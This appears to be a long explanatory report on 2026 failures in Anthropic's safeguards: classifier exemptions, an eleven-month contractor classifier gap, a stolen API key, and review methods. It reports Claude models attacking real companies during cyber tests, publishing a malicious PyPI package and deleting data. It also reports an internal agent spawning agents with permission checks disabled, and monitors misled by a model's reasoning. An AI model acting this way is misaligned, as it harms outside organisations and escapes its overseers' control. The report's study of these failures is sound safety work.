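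There are good reasons to think that d is well below 90%. People who want free computing can instead use stolen API keys, which give them direct use of the model without having to keep an agent under control. Hijacking could therefore not be worth a thief's time, even if it works.

A weapon-maker also needs much less from the model than someone stealing computing for profit. The thief needs a large volume of output at low cost, and the victim may notice the usage on the bill. Someone working on a weapon might need answers to only dozens of questions, and would accept a method too slow and unreliable for the thief.

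Anthropic has better reasons for its conclusion. The attacker would have to find an agent with the right exemption, get the answers back out, and keep or regain control for weeks. The model might still refuse, because an exemption doesn't remove its training. The kind of novice Anthropic has in mind for known weapons would struggle with all of this. A well-funded team might manage it, but could probably find an easier route, such as getting one of its members a job at an exempted company.

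The rating may well be right, but the absence of large-scale computing theft is only weak evidence for it. That evidence will also become outdated as companies give more agents classifier exemptions and web access. A simple precaution is to give an agent both only when its task requires them.

### What an exemption should specify

An exemption is safer when it covers only what the work requires. It should name a person, because a company can't tell who used a shared exemption or withdraw it from one employee. Anthropic's exemptions for large organisations have named individuals since November 2025. If an agent will use the exemption, it should name the agent and a person responsible for that agent.

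It should also state the purpose, so that a reviewer can tell whether a vaccine researcher's questions about nerve agents are part of the job. The purpose also determines which classifier to turn off. A penetration tester needs the cyber classifier off but doesn't need unfiltered answers about virology.

The exemption should apply to a named model, since a customer who can be trusted with one model may not be safe with a much stronger successor. It should also expire unless someone renews it. People change jobs and projects end, and an exemption the customer no longer needs can still be used by someone who steals the key.

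Finally, the developer needs a record of what the person did with the exemption. A classifier can keep scoring the traffic without blocking it, so that reviewers can compare the flagged requests with the stated purpose. Reviewers also need the conversations themselves. Anthropic has found several cases in which attackers used a customer's compromised account or key against that customer, and it found them only by looking across many requests over time. It is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers whose data it does not currently store. For exempted users, 30 days may still be too short, because Anthropic expects a weapons project to take weeks or months.

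## How did contractor traffic run for eleven months without biological classifiers?

From May 2025 to April 2026, no traffic on Anthropic's human feedback platforms went through the blocking classifiers for biological weapons. Roughly 50,000 contractors used Claude on these platforms, in about 133 million exchanges, and none of them needed an exemption of this kind to use it without the classifiers. Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026, in section 4.5.8.2.2 of its second Risk Report, and The Next Web has published the fullest account of it.

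### What the contractors were doing

A language model first learns from a huge body of text and then goes through post-training, which is meant to make it more useful and safer. Anthropic's page about model training describes one part of this work, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, human reviewers judge them on qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and the judgements are used in further training. Some of these reviewers work for outside firms. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources of training data.

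The Next Web reports that the vast majority of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model. They could ask their own questions and follow up on whatever was unclear, which is the kind of tutoring that Anthropic worries about most. A reviewer who only compares ready-made answers poses little risk, because someone else has chosen the question.

The classifiers were off for every contractor, whatever the task. Anthropic could have had a good reason to turn them off for some contractors, whose job was red-teaming, which meant asking for harmful things on purpose. Developers need this work because they can't easily train a model to refuse a request if they don't know that it would have answered. If a classifier blocks the answer, nobody finds out what the model would have written. But exempting only red-teaming traffic would have required someone to decide which contractors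 needed the exemption.

### One flag with two effects

The cause was a flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. A flag is a setting attached to a request that determines how the system handles it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's teams used the same infrastructure as the contractors. That may be how the contractors' traffic came to carry the flag, but neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is explains who applied it or whether this was deliberate.

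When a contractor sent a message with this flag attached, the system didn't block anything, however dangerous the question or the answer. It also kept no record of alerts. Anthropic says flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The statement doesn't make clear whether the classifiers scored the messages and the system discarded the results, or whether the classifiers never ran on them.

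The gap lasted so long largely because the flag turned off the classifiers' alerts as well as their blocking. Contractors got their answers and had nothing to complain about, and reviewers had no alerts to investigate. If the flag had turned off only the blocking, a reviewer who opened an alert would have found a dangerous question with a complete answer, and someone would eventually have asked why the system had let it through. If it had turned off only the alerts, contractors would have kept running into blocked answers, and some would have complained, as Claude's users do about false alarms.

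Someone reading only the alerts can't tell a platform with no working classifier from one where nobody asks anything dangerous. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) argues that a defence and the record of what it catches should not depend on the same switch, because one mistake would then remove both.

The absence of alerts should still have looked odd. Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's older pair of classifiers refused about 0.073% of ordinary production traffic. The contractors averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day. At the same rate, their traffic would have set off about 290 alerts a day, or some 97,000 over the eleven months, most of them false alarms. The real rate might have been quite different, since contractors don't use Claude the way customers do. But some of them were asking for help with weapons as part of their job, so a count of zero was not believable.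 Anyone who had compared the number of alerts from each access path could have spotted the problem within days.

The gap was also harder to notice because it had existed from the start. When a working classifier breaks, the number of alerts drops, and someone may notice. But the contractor platforms had lacked biological classifiers since May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, so there was no earlier period of normal alerts to compare with. Ai.rud.is calls the episode an "outage", although the classifiers had never covered this traffic.

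The conversations themselves survived. Anthropic had kept transcripts, which it later searched with another Claude model, and it reported finding no clearly concerning misuse.

### How much access the contractors had

Each contractor had about 2,660 exchanges on average, or around 55 a week if they all worked for the whole period. They almost certainly didn't, so some must have had far more exchanges than others. Even so, the average is well above the dozens of questions that Anthropic thinks a novice weapon-maker would need to ask, so the number of exchanges would not have limited such a person.

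The Next Web, ai.rud.is and thezvi call the 133 million units exchanges, while *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* calls them conversations. If an exchange is one message and its reply, there would be fewer than 133 million conversations, because an open-ended conversation usually has several exchanges. The distinction matters for risk because the danger lies in follow-up questions, so ten million long conversations would worry a biosecurity specialist more than 133 million single questions.

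The total probably also includes traffic to weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, that Anthropic deliberately leaves without biological classifiers. Contractors using Sonnet 4 had the same protection as the public, so those exchanges were not part of a safeguard gap. None of the four accounts gives each model's share of the traffic, so the 133 million is best read as an upper limit on the exchanges that lacked a safeguard they should have had.

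The missing breakdown by model also makes it hard to judge how dangerous the remaining exchanges could have been. Anthropic named Claude Opus 4.6 as its most capable model in February 2026 and judged that it could not yet help a well-resourced team make novel weapons, or give a novice enough help to do so. If that judgement was right, and if contractors used nothing stronger, the gap mattered mostly for known weapons. But contractors help to train models, so some of them may have talked to versions that were not yet public. An unfinished version might be more capable than anything on sale, and it might also refuse less reliably, because a model learns much of its refusal behaviour in post-training. (A few contractors did reach the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, with no biological classifiers, through a stolen API key.)

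Trained refusals were the main safeguard left to stop contractors from getting dangerous answers, and they had added little protection in Sharma and colleagues' tests. Most contractors would not have known how to get around a refusal, or wanted to, but the red-teamers were being paid to practise doing so.

### Who had checked the contractors?

Anthropic had left the vetting to outside vendors, and it has since written that many of them "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 actors are the weaker of the two kinds of attacker that Anthropic plans for, so these vendors could hardly have kept out a well-funded team that wanted to place one of its members.

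The vendors' checks could easily fail to catch an attacker because a data-labelling firm mainly needs to know whether applicants can do the work. The typical attacker in Anthropic's threat model has roughly an undergraduate science degree, which would make them a good candidate for rating answers about biology. Unless they had a relevant criminal record or said something alarming, an ordinary hiring process would give the firm little reason to reject them.

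Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a role would have suited an attacker especially well. A colleague who happened to read the transcript might have been suspicious of anyone else who kept asking how to culture a pathogen, but a red-teamer asking the same questions would have seemed to be doing their job.

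An attacker who planned this would have had to know or guess that the gap existed, and Anthropic itself doesn't seem to have known for most of the period. A more likely danger is that someone already working on the platform had or developed bad intentions and noticed that answers were never cut off partway. This risk depends more on the number of contractors than on the number of exchanges. If one person in a million wanted to make a biological weapon, a group of 50,000 would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. At one in 100,000, the chance would be about 39%. Nobody knows the real rate, and most people who want such a weapon would never get near making one. But checks that can't screen out even a basic attacker do little to reduce these chances.

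Contractors also had reasons not to misuse the model. Their vendor presumably knew their names and payment details, and Anthropic was buying the conversations, so contractors could expect someone to read at least some of them. Someone using a public account under a false name would have less to fear from a later investigation. But the risk of being caught deters only people who expect to be within reach when an investigation starts, and it is a much weaker safeguard than a classifier that blocks the answer.

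Anthropic treated its trusted customers far more strictly during the same months. About six months into the gap, it limited exemptions at large organisations to employees who could show a need. The contractors didn't have to request an exemption or show a need, so the stricter rules didn't affect them. There were about five times as many contractors as exemptions available to one major life sciences company.

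### Why the February 2026 report missed the platforms

Anthropic published its first Risk Report on 24 February 2026, about nine months into the gap. The report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", but Anthropic has since revised the rating for that period upwards. The August report explains that the earlier one "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

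The platforms fell within the February report's stated scope, since Anthropic had presented it as a "risk assessment of Anthropic's activities as a whole", covering even models that it ran only internally. The report's structure is a more likely reason for the omission. Its chapter on known weapons describes the threat, the relevant models and what they can do, then takes the safeguards one at a time, such as classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and the bounty programme. This is a good way to find out whether a safeguard is strong, but it doesn't require anyone to list every access path and check that the safeguard is running on each.

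The February report discussed traffic that bypassed the classifiers, including exempted customers, Claude Gov and possible classifier outages. Anthropic had made or could foresee all of these exceptions. Nobody had chosen to exempt the contractor traffic, so it wouldn't have appeared on a list of chosen exemptions. It may also have been easy to think of contractors as part of model development, while deployment safeguards mostly concern the people who use the model afterwards.

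Anthropic's plans at the time would not have exposed the mistake either. For this category of risk, it intended to keep watching for new universal jailbreaks and to develop its access controls for exemptions. Both plans relied on classifiers checking every request without an exemption. Offline monitoring might have caught dangerous conversations, but Anthropic had already de-emphasized it.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic knew about the gap in February and kept quiet. Ai.rud.is describes it as a gap the company hadn't noticed. The February report was wrong because Anthropic believed the classifiers were running where they weren't, and outside readers had no way to check.

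### How the gap closed

The gap ended in April 2026, but The Next Web, ai.rud.is and *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* do not explain how Anthropic found it. Anthropic may have found it through the stolen API key. An outside tip led Anthropic to that theft in the same month and on the same platforms, and engineers working out what the thieves could reach might well have noticed that the classifiers were off. This is a guess, since none of the three sources makes the connection. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* does say that faults of this sort usually surface when engineers investigate an unrelated problem, but it is generalising from several incidents and offers no evidence about this one.

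How the gap was found would affect how reassuring the repair is. If a scheduled check of every access path found it, Anthropic has a method that works, although it took eleven months. If the discovery was luck, similar gaps could remain undetected elsewhere. thezvi is inclined to worry about the second case. He finds it troubling that mistakes like this last so long and reach such a scale, and says that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had used a route without classifiers rather than a jailbreak.

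The end date also doesn't show how quickly Anthropic acted. Anthropic contained the stolen key within 90 minutes of learning about it, but there is no comparable figure for the missing classifiers. If the February report reflects what the company knew, the gap went unnoticed for at least nine of the eleven months. It could have stayed unnoticed for the remaining weeks, or someone could have been working on a fix.

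Three things needed fixing. The contractors' traffic needed classifiers, and the April date implies that it now has them. The flag needed to stop suppressing alerts, because otherwise the next group to receive it by mistake would be just as hard to notice. The vendors also needed better screening, at least for any red-teamers who still have to work with the classifiers off. Anthropic says in a footnote that a threat actor could probably have got in through a vendor "before April 2026", which suggests that something about this route changed that month. The vendors may now screen people properly, or a job with one of them may simply no longer come with unfiltered access.

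Anthropic publicly disclosed the gap about four months after it was closed. The company says it publishes failures like this one partly so that other developers will check their own systems for the same fault.

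## What other faults have opened routes around safeguards?

The contractor platforms had a second fault. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key. According to The Next Web, they used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview running without biological classifiers.

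This fault involved far fewer people than the eleven-month gap but a much more dangerous model. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had likely crossed CB-1, and these contractors had no permission to use it. They could have asked many questions in two weeks, though probably not enough to complete a whole weapons project.

Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of receiving a tip about it and closed the route the same day, but by then the route had been open for weeks. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is mentions an alarm from Anthropic's own systems.

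The known harm is small. The contractors didn't reach the model's weights or any customer data. According to ai.rud.is, they came in through the vendor's environment, not the system that serves paying customers. Anthropic reviewed the logs and rated the risk as low. thezvi agrees that a weapons project is unlikely, and worries more that someone collected the answers to train a competing model.

Bloomberg reported in the same month that a private online group had gained access to Mythos Preview. This may be the same event as the stolen key, but that is unconfirmed, and neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is mentions the group in its account of the key. If it was the same event, access may have spread from the contractors to people no vendor had vetted. Otherwise, access to Anthropic's most closely held model leaked twice at about the same time.

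### Cyber tests that reached real companies

In the next case, Anthropic had deliberately removed the cyber classifiers, as it does when measuring how well a model can attack computer systems. It tests this with a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The practice machine should sit in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the internet.

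Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth, from January. All four involved an open connection in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, names the partner as Irregular and blames the open connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies.

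The instructions made things worse. They told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false, and they didn't list the systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic describes what followed in seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.
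- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to the fictional target, in four separate runs. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, and stopped when it worked out that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found the first three cases only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. The search covered 141,006 runs but missed the January case, which turned up in August. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

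The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticized Anthropic in a letter because the earliest incident known at the time, from April, had gone undetected for about three months and nothing in the company's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have found it. Including the January case, the longest delay was about seven months.

Anthropic largely concedes this in its post of 31 August. It says it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards and had been relying mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In early April it had begun a company-wide security drive, which moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but the drive missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

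### Was the open connection the whole cause?

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they mistook them for simulated ones. On this view, sealing the sandbox would fix the problem.

Anthropic later reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the surrounding task, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now thinks that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

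The internal research model stopped on its own, but that is not very reassuring either. When the researchers reran the episode from different points, the model kept attacking most of the time.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. A clear list of permitted targets might therefore have prevented that incident, whereas stopping Mythos 5 required a safeguard outside the model.

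Anthropic's results suggest that the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents the company studied in depth. This is Anthropic's finding about its own product, but it fits the nature of the attacks, which were openly offensive work rather than disguised requests. However, the tests required those classifiers to be off.

Reviewing transcripts afterwards would have worked less well. When Anthropic ran its new offline monitors on the same transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly stated that the environment was simulated, and treated that claim as true.

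### A test with the internet on by design

Agents can take unsanctioned action against real people or organisations even when there is no mistake in the network settings. In a test at the end of July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave several models internet access during a cyber exercise. An agent took such action in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 actions in total, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

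The most serious was an attempt to get hidden malicious code accepted into an open-source project. It failed, as did the others. The institute knows of no resulting real-world harm, according to its technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026).

The institute found the problem much sooner than Anthropic had. The runs took place from 25 to 28 July, and the institute reported the incident publicly on 4 August, so discovery took at most ten days. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

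According to IntelliNews, Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days before the institute's runs began. The institute may not have known why, since Anthropic didn't publish its own incidents until 30 July. But OpenAI's disclosure was already public, and Anthropic might have prevented what happened in the institute's runs by promptly and privately warning everyone testing Mythos 5 without classifiers. It isn't clear from any of the accounts whether Anthropic gave such a warning.

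A sealed sandbox would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but the institute couldn't have used one if its test needed the internet. A test like that depends on clear limits, somebody watching while the agent works, and the model's own restraint. Mythos 5 had shown too little restraint. In Anthropic's later simulation of its PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying those rates to the real world because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

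### The agent that deleted the jobs

Anthropic's own staff also use agents, and one of these agents bypassed two controls at once. An employee gave it an open-ended task on a computing cluster with what Anthropic calls very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. These checks are access controls that require an agent to get approval before it does something risky.

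The offline monitoring also did not cover the new agents or the employee's own use of AI. One of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs running on the cluster, and Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone.

Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. This is plausible, since agents routinely clean up after a task, but ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic can't confirm it without a monitoring record. The lost jobs are the only known harm. Neither ai.rud.is nor thezvi reports when this happened, how long such agents had been running unmonitored, or what the sensitive resources were.

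How long the old instructions were in use matters more than the number of jobs. A deletion is hard to miss, but an agent that only read something it shouldn't have would have left the cluster looking normal. If the instructions had been in use for months, earlier agents could have done that without anyone knowing.

Anthropic says it now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. The case is typical of real failures, according to thezvi. He argues that any particular mistake this basic is unlikely, but a company has so many opportunities to make one that it will eventually make some.

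### A few days without a defence against copying

The last case is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on Claude's answers. The new model may gain some of Claude's dangerous abilities without its classifiers or refusals, and Anthropic cannot control who uses it.

For someone trying to copy a model, the most useful material is its reasoning. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown users a summary of that reasoning instead of the original. But an agent also writes short explanations between its actions, and these contain some of the same information. For Fable 5, Anthropic added a second defence: Claude Haiku 4.5 replaces any such explanation of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase.

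For a few days after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a bug made this second defence less effective on one deployment surface (a product or interface through which customers use the model). Ai.rud.is doesn't report which surface, how Anthropic found the bug or whether anyone exploited it.

How much the bug exposed depends partly on how well the defences normally work. Anthropic tested them by training base models on real transcripts and measuring the improvement. With the defences on, the trained models improved clearly less at programming and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. The company calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone who deliberately tries to bypass them. For biology, the bug may therefore have removed little protection.

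A few days could have been long enough to copy the model's programming and cyberattack abilities. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in high-risk abilities. Collecting 10,000 in three days means about 140 an hour, which an automated operation spread over many accounts could manage. A novice who needs weeks of tutoring gains little from a gap of a few days, but a copier can save transcripts in that time and still use them after the bug is fixed.

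### Has any other developer reported such faults?

The closest case is one that OpenAI disclosed in July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated sandbox during a test of their cyber abilities and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI projects. They got out through a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas Anthropic's models had no sealed sandbox to escape.

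The accounts of these incidents contain no mention of a comparable disclosure by Google, Meta or xAI. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's report about its own safeguards. That is one outlet's judgement, and a lack of disclosures doesn't show that the other companies have fewer faults. Anthropic had nothing to disclose about its cyber evaluations until 23 July because it hadn't examined them for problems.

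Anthropic's list is incomplete. The company asked a copy of Mythos 5 to review a draft of the August report, and the review criticised the draft for redacting an entire incident, which it described as among the most informative about how well Claude's behaviour matches what Anthropic intends. Readers can't tell whether that incident involved a safeguard like the ones discussed here.

### Sorting the faults by cause

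Most of these cases have more than one cause. The table includes the eleven-month gap on the contractor platforms.

| Cause | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| Exemption wider than its purpose | Contractor platforms; Anthropic's cyber evaluations; the internal agent |
| Access path missing from the inventory | Contractor platforms; Anthropic's cyber evaluations |
| Vetting left to others | Contractor platforms; the stolen key |
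| Leaked credentials | The stolen key |
| Fault on one surface | The defence against copying |
| Records lost with the control | Contractor platforms; the internal agent |

An exemption can be too wide in several ways. On the contractor platforms, it covered too many people. In the cyber evaluations, it covered the right model and task but wasn't limited to practice machines. Old instructions let the internal agent skip permission checks on a cluster where a mistake could do real damage.

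"Missing from the inventory" means that the people assessing the risk left out a whole route. Anthropic says this happened with both the contractor platforms and third-party evaluations. The internal agent doesn't belong in that row, because Anthropic knew that its monitoring left out some employees. It hadn't yet closed that gap, which had more to do with priorities than with knowledge.

Several faults combined in the stolen key incident. A leaked key normally gives a thief the same access as its owner, and on most of Anthropic's access paths the biological classifiers would still have applied. This key opened a path without them, to a model its users weren't supposed to reach, and the people who took it had been vetted only by their vendors. If any one of those faults had been absent, the incident would have been much less serious. Anthropic had similarly relied on the evaluation partner,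 but to check a network connection rather than to vet people.

The loss of records mattered more in the internal agent's case than on the contractor platforms, because Anthropic could still search the contractors' transcripts but can only guess what the agent was trying to do.

In the British test, the agents did things that nobody had approved, which doesn't fit any of these causes well. The institute had permission to use the model without classifiers and intended the agents to have internet access, and the published accounts mention no theft or misconfiguration. A developer that fixed every cause in the table would still be at risk of agents acting this way.

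Anthropic's routine monitoring is not known to have first detected any of these faults. The stolen key was discovered through an outside tip, the first three evaluation incidents through a rival's announcement, and the agent incident through a visible accident. Anthropic found the January incident while gathering transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator it had asked to investigate. The published accounts don't explain how the contractor gap and the copying bug were discovered. This pattern may partly reflect which faults get reported, since a risk report is unlikely to cover a fault that monitoring catches within an hour.

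Controls on training data have also failed unnoticed. Anthropic had filters to keep a set of transcripts about deceptive AI behaviour out of its training data. According to thezvi, the filters were misconfigured and let the transcripts through for several generations of models. Anthropic discovered this while investigating odd behaviour in a recent model.

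## How does a developer search past traffic for misuse?

A developer can often close a safeguard gap within hours of finding it, but closing it doesn't reveal whether anyone took advantage while it was open. To learn that, the developer has to search stored conversations for misuse that no safeguard caught or recorded at the time. Such a search, called a retrospective review, has seven steps:

1. Decide which period and which access paths to search.
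2. Recover the stored transcripts.
3. Run a classifier over them to pick out the suspicious ones.
4. Set aside testing that the developer had authorised.
5. Have people read the rest.
6. Trace anything worrying to an account, and check what else that account did.
7. Act on the findings, for example by closing accounts or warning victims.

### Choosing what to search

The first step was easy for the contractor traffic because the biological classifiers hadn't run on any of it, so Anthropic had to search all eleven months. If a gap affects only some requests, the developer has to work out which ones, and the same fault may have damaged the records it needs to do so.

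Anthropic had more trouble with this step in July 2026, when it reviewed its cyber evaluations to find out whether Claude had ever reached the open internet during a test that should have been sealed. It identified 141,006 runs in which it thought this could have happened and, to save time, relied on an AI agent to search them. The search found three intrusions.

Anthropic initially missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. When it scanned that set in August, it found a fourth intrusion in one of them. The weak point had therefore been the choice of which transcripts to scan, since the company could recognise an intrusion when it scanned the relevant transcript.

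Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many. These included records from model training and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four intrusions Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* incorrectly reports that this scan was needed to find the four.

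Finding the four known cases again was a useful check on the method, though all four came from one partner's evaluations and may have shared features that made them easy to find. The two-stage search was also practical because web addresses have a recognisable form that a scan can find with little compute. Reviewing text for dangerous biology requires a method that can interpret its meaning, because there is no comparable form to scan for.

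### From 133 million exchanges to 92 transcripts

A person who spent ten seconds on each of the contractors' 133 million exchanges would need about 185 working years to read them all. Anthropic instead had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn, meaning every message a person had sent, and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 served as a prompted classifier, which is a general-purpose model that works from written instructions. A prompted classifier needs no training of its own, unlike the live classifiers, which Anthropic trains on large sets of examples.

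Reading only the human turns saves a lot of computation, because a model's answers tend to be much longer than the questions. But some questions look harmful only when read with their answers, which is why Cunningham and colleagues built a classifier that reads both. Someone who split a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces might therefore have escaped this review too.

Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web reports where they came from and how many of them staff read:

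| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Reported as read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

At the rate at which Anthropic's older live classifiers refused ordinary requests, the contractors would have set off about 97,000 alerts, roughly 80 times the actual total. Part of the difference may be because Sonnet 5 raised fewer false alarms and because one transcript can contain several exchanges. The total also depends on how dangerous a message has to look before the model rates it high risk. A developer has to set that threshold according to how much its reviewers can read, because a team that read 200 transcripts a day would need well over a year to read 97,000.

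Setting aside authorised testing reduced the work much further, because Anthropic's own teams and the red-teamers accounted for about 95% of the flagged transcripts. Many of these people would have had good reasons to ask for harmful things, but staff couldn't tell from a job title why someone asked a particular question. Anthropic thinks an attacker could have got a red-teaming job, in which case the attacker's transcripts would have been among those that staff mostly didn't read.

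The random sample of 30, about 8% of the red-teaming group, was a partial check on this. Comparing each transcript with the person's assignment would be more targeted. A red-teamer who gets a dangerous answer has shown what the test was meant to show, so a reviewer might look for red-teamers who kept asking after that, especially about practical problems the test didn't need to cover.

The Next Web doesn't mention anyone reading the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams. Employees are probably a smaller risk than contractors Anthropic never vetted, but the company's plans, as thezvi quotes them, still include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for "concerning behavior by insiders", both human and AI.

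The staff who read the 92 transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the same information could serve an honest or a harmful purpose. Reading such a conversation more closely may not reveal the person's purpose, because people rarely explain why they want to know something. A reviewer can learn more from who the person was and what else they asked.

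### Following one person across conversations

Each question in a long weapons project might look innocent on its own. Suppose a weapon-maker is only 1.2 times as likely as an ordinary biologist to ask a typical one. A single question then barely changes the odds that the user is a weapon-maker, but fifty, if each were independent evidence, would multiply those odds by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. That would raise a one in a million chance to nearly 1%.

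Real questions aren't independent, since an honest virologist may also ask fifty questions about the same virus. The true figure would therefore be lower, and even 1% would justify only a closer look. But a review that scores each transcript separately can't combine the evidence. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is mentions Anthropic grouping the contractors' transcripts by person. Anthropic found it reassuring that most conversations were short, but a contractor could have spread one project over many of them.

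To group transcripts by person, a developer needs a reliable identifier for each person. On the contractor platforms, it might also need the vendors' help to match an identifier to a name. Shared accounts make the grouping harder, and an attacker can use several accounts at once.

The log review after the API-key theft was narrower. Anthropic knew which key the contractors had taken and roughly when they had used it, so it could start with the suspects' requests. It also had much less authorised testing to set aside, because the contractors had no permission to use the key. thezvi's account of this review does not describe the method or give the number of conversations.

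A search for weapons questions could still have missed attempts to copy the model, which thezvi considers the most likely misuse in that case. Someone collecting answers to train a competing model may ask about ordinary programming, so no single question would look wrong. A reviewer would have to look at the number of requests, how evenly they were spaced, and whether they covered one subject after another.

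### Acting before the review is finished

Anthropic found nothing in the contractor transcripts that called for action against a particular person, but the evaluation review did require action, which Anthropic began before the review ended. On the first day, a Thursday, it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It identified the three intrusions on Friday. Anthropic says it notified the evaluation partner and the three affected organisations the following Monday, although it had trouble reaching one of them.

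Stopping early made sense because a few days without evaluations would do much less harm than another intrusion. It was also important to tell the victims quickly, since they couldn't change their stolen passwords until they knew about the theft.

If a review finds deliberate misuse, the developer can close the account, but it may first want to see who else is involved. It can also retrain its live classifiers on the attacker's wording.

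### Searching ordinary traffic

A retrospective review starts with a known fault, but developers also search everyday traffic when they don't know of any fault. They then have no fixed period or access path to begin from, and they may not know what kind of misuse to look for.

Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in December 2024, helps with the second problem. A model first writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. The system turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations with similar numbers. A model gives each group a title and arranges the groups under broader headings. An analyst browsing these headings can notice, for instance, that many accounts are asking for nearly identical marketing text. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam, even though no single conversation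 would have looked like a violation.

Clio is a poor tool for finding a lone weapon-maker. To protect privacy, it discards groups with too few people, so one person's unusual questions would either be discarded with such a group or be included in a larger one about microbiology.

Hierarchical summarisation follows individual users or tasks more closely. A model summarises each conversation or each step of an agent's work, then summarises those summaries. Fifty conversations of 3,000 words each come to 150,000 words, but fifty 60-word summaries come to 3,000, which a model or a person can read in one go. The reader can then open the original text behind anything odd. Each round of summarising loses detail, though, and a single alarming sentence in a long conversation may be left out of the first summary. Anthropic uses such a tool in its internal monitoring to flag the most worrying agent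 actions for its researchers.

The third method is to analyse all the requests from one account together. This can catch best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. Each version may look like a clumsy request, but hundreds in a row are easy to recognise. This method can also catch a stolen key if the account's requests suddenly become unlike any its owner sent before.

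### What detected misuse looks like

Anthropic's September threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes operations that the company found and disrupted in seven areas, including biological misuse, fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. In one biological case, according to WDBO, someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful.

A request like that is alarming, but it isn't proof of a weapons plan, because some scientists study how viruses become more dangerous in order to prepare for outbreaks. An investigator would want to know whether the person had a laboratory, an employer and a plausible project, and whether the questions were moving towards production or release.

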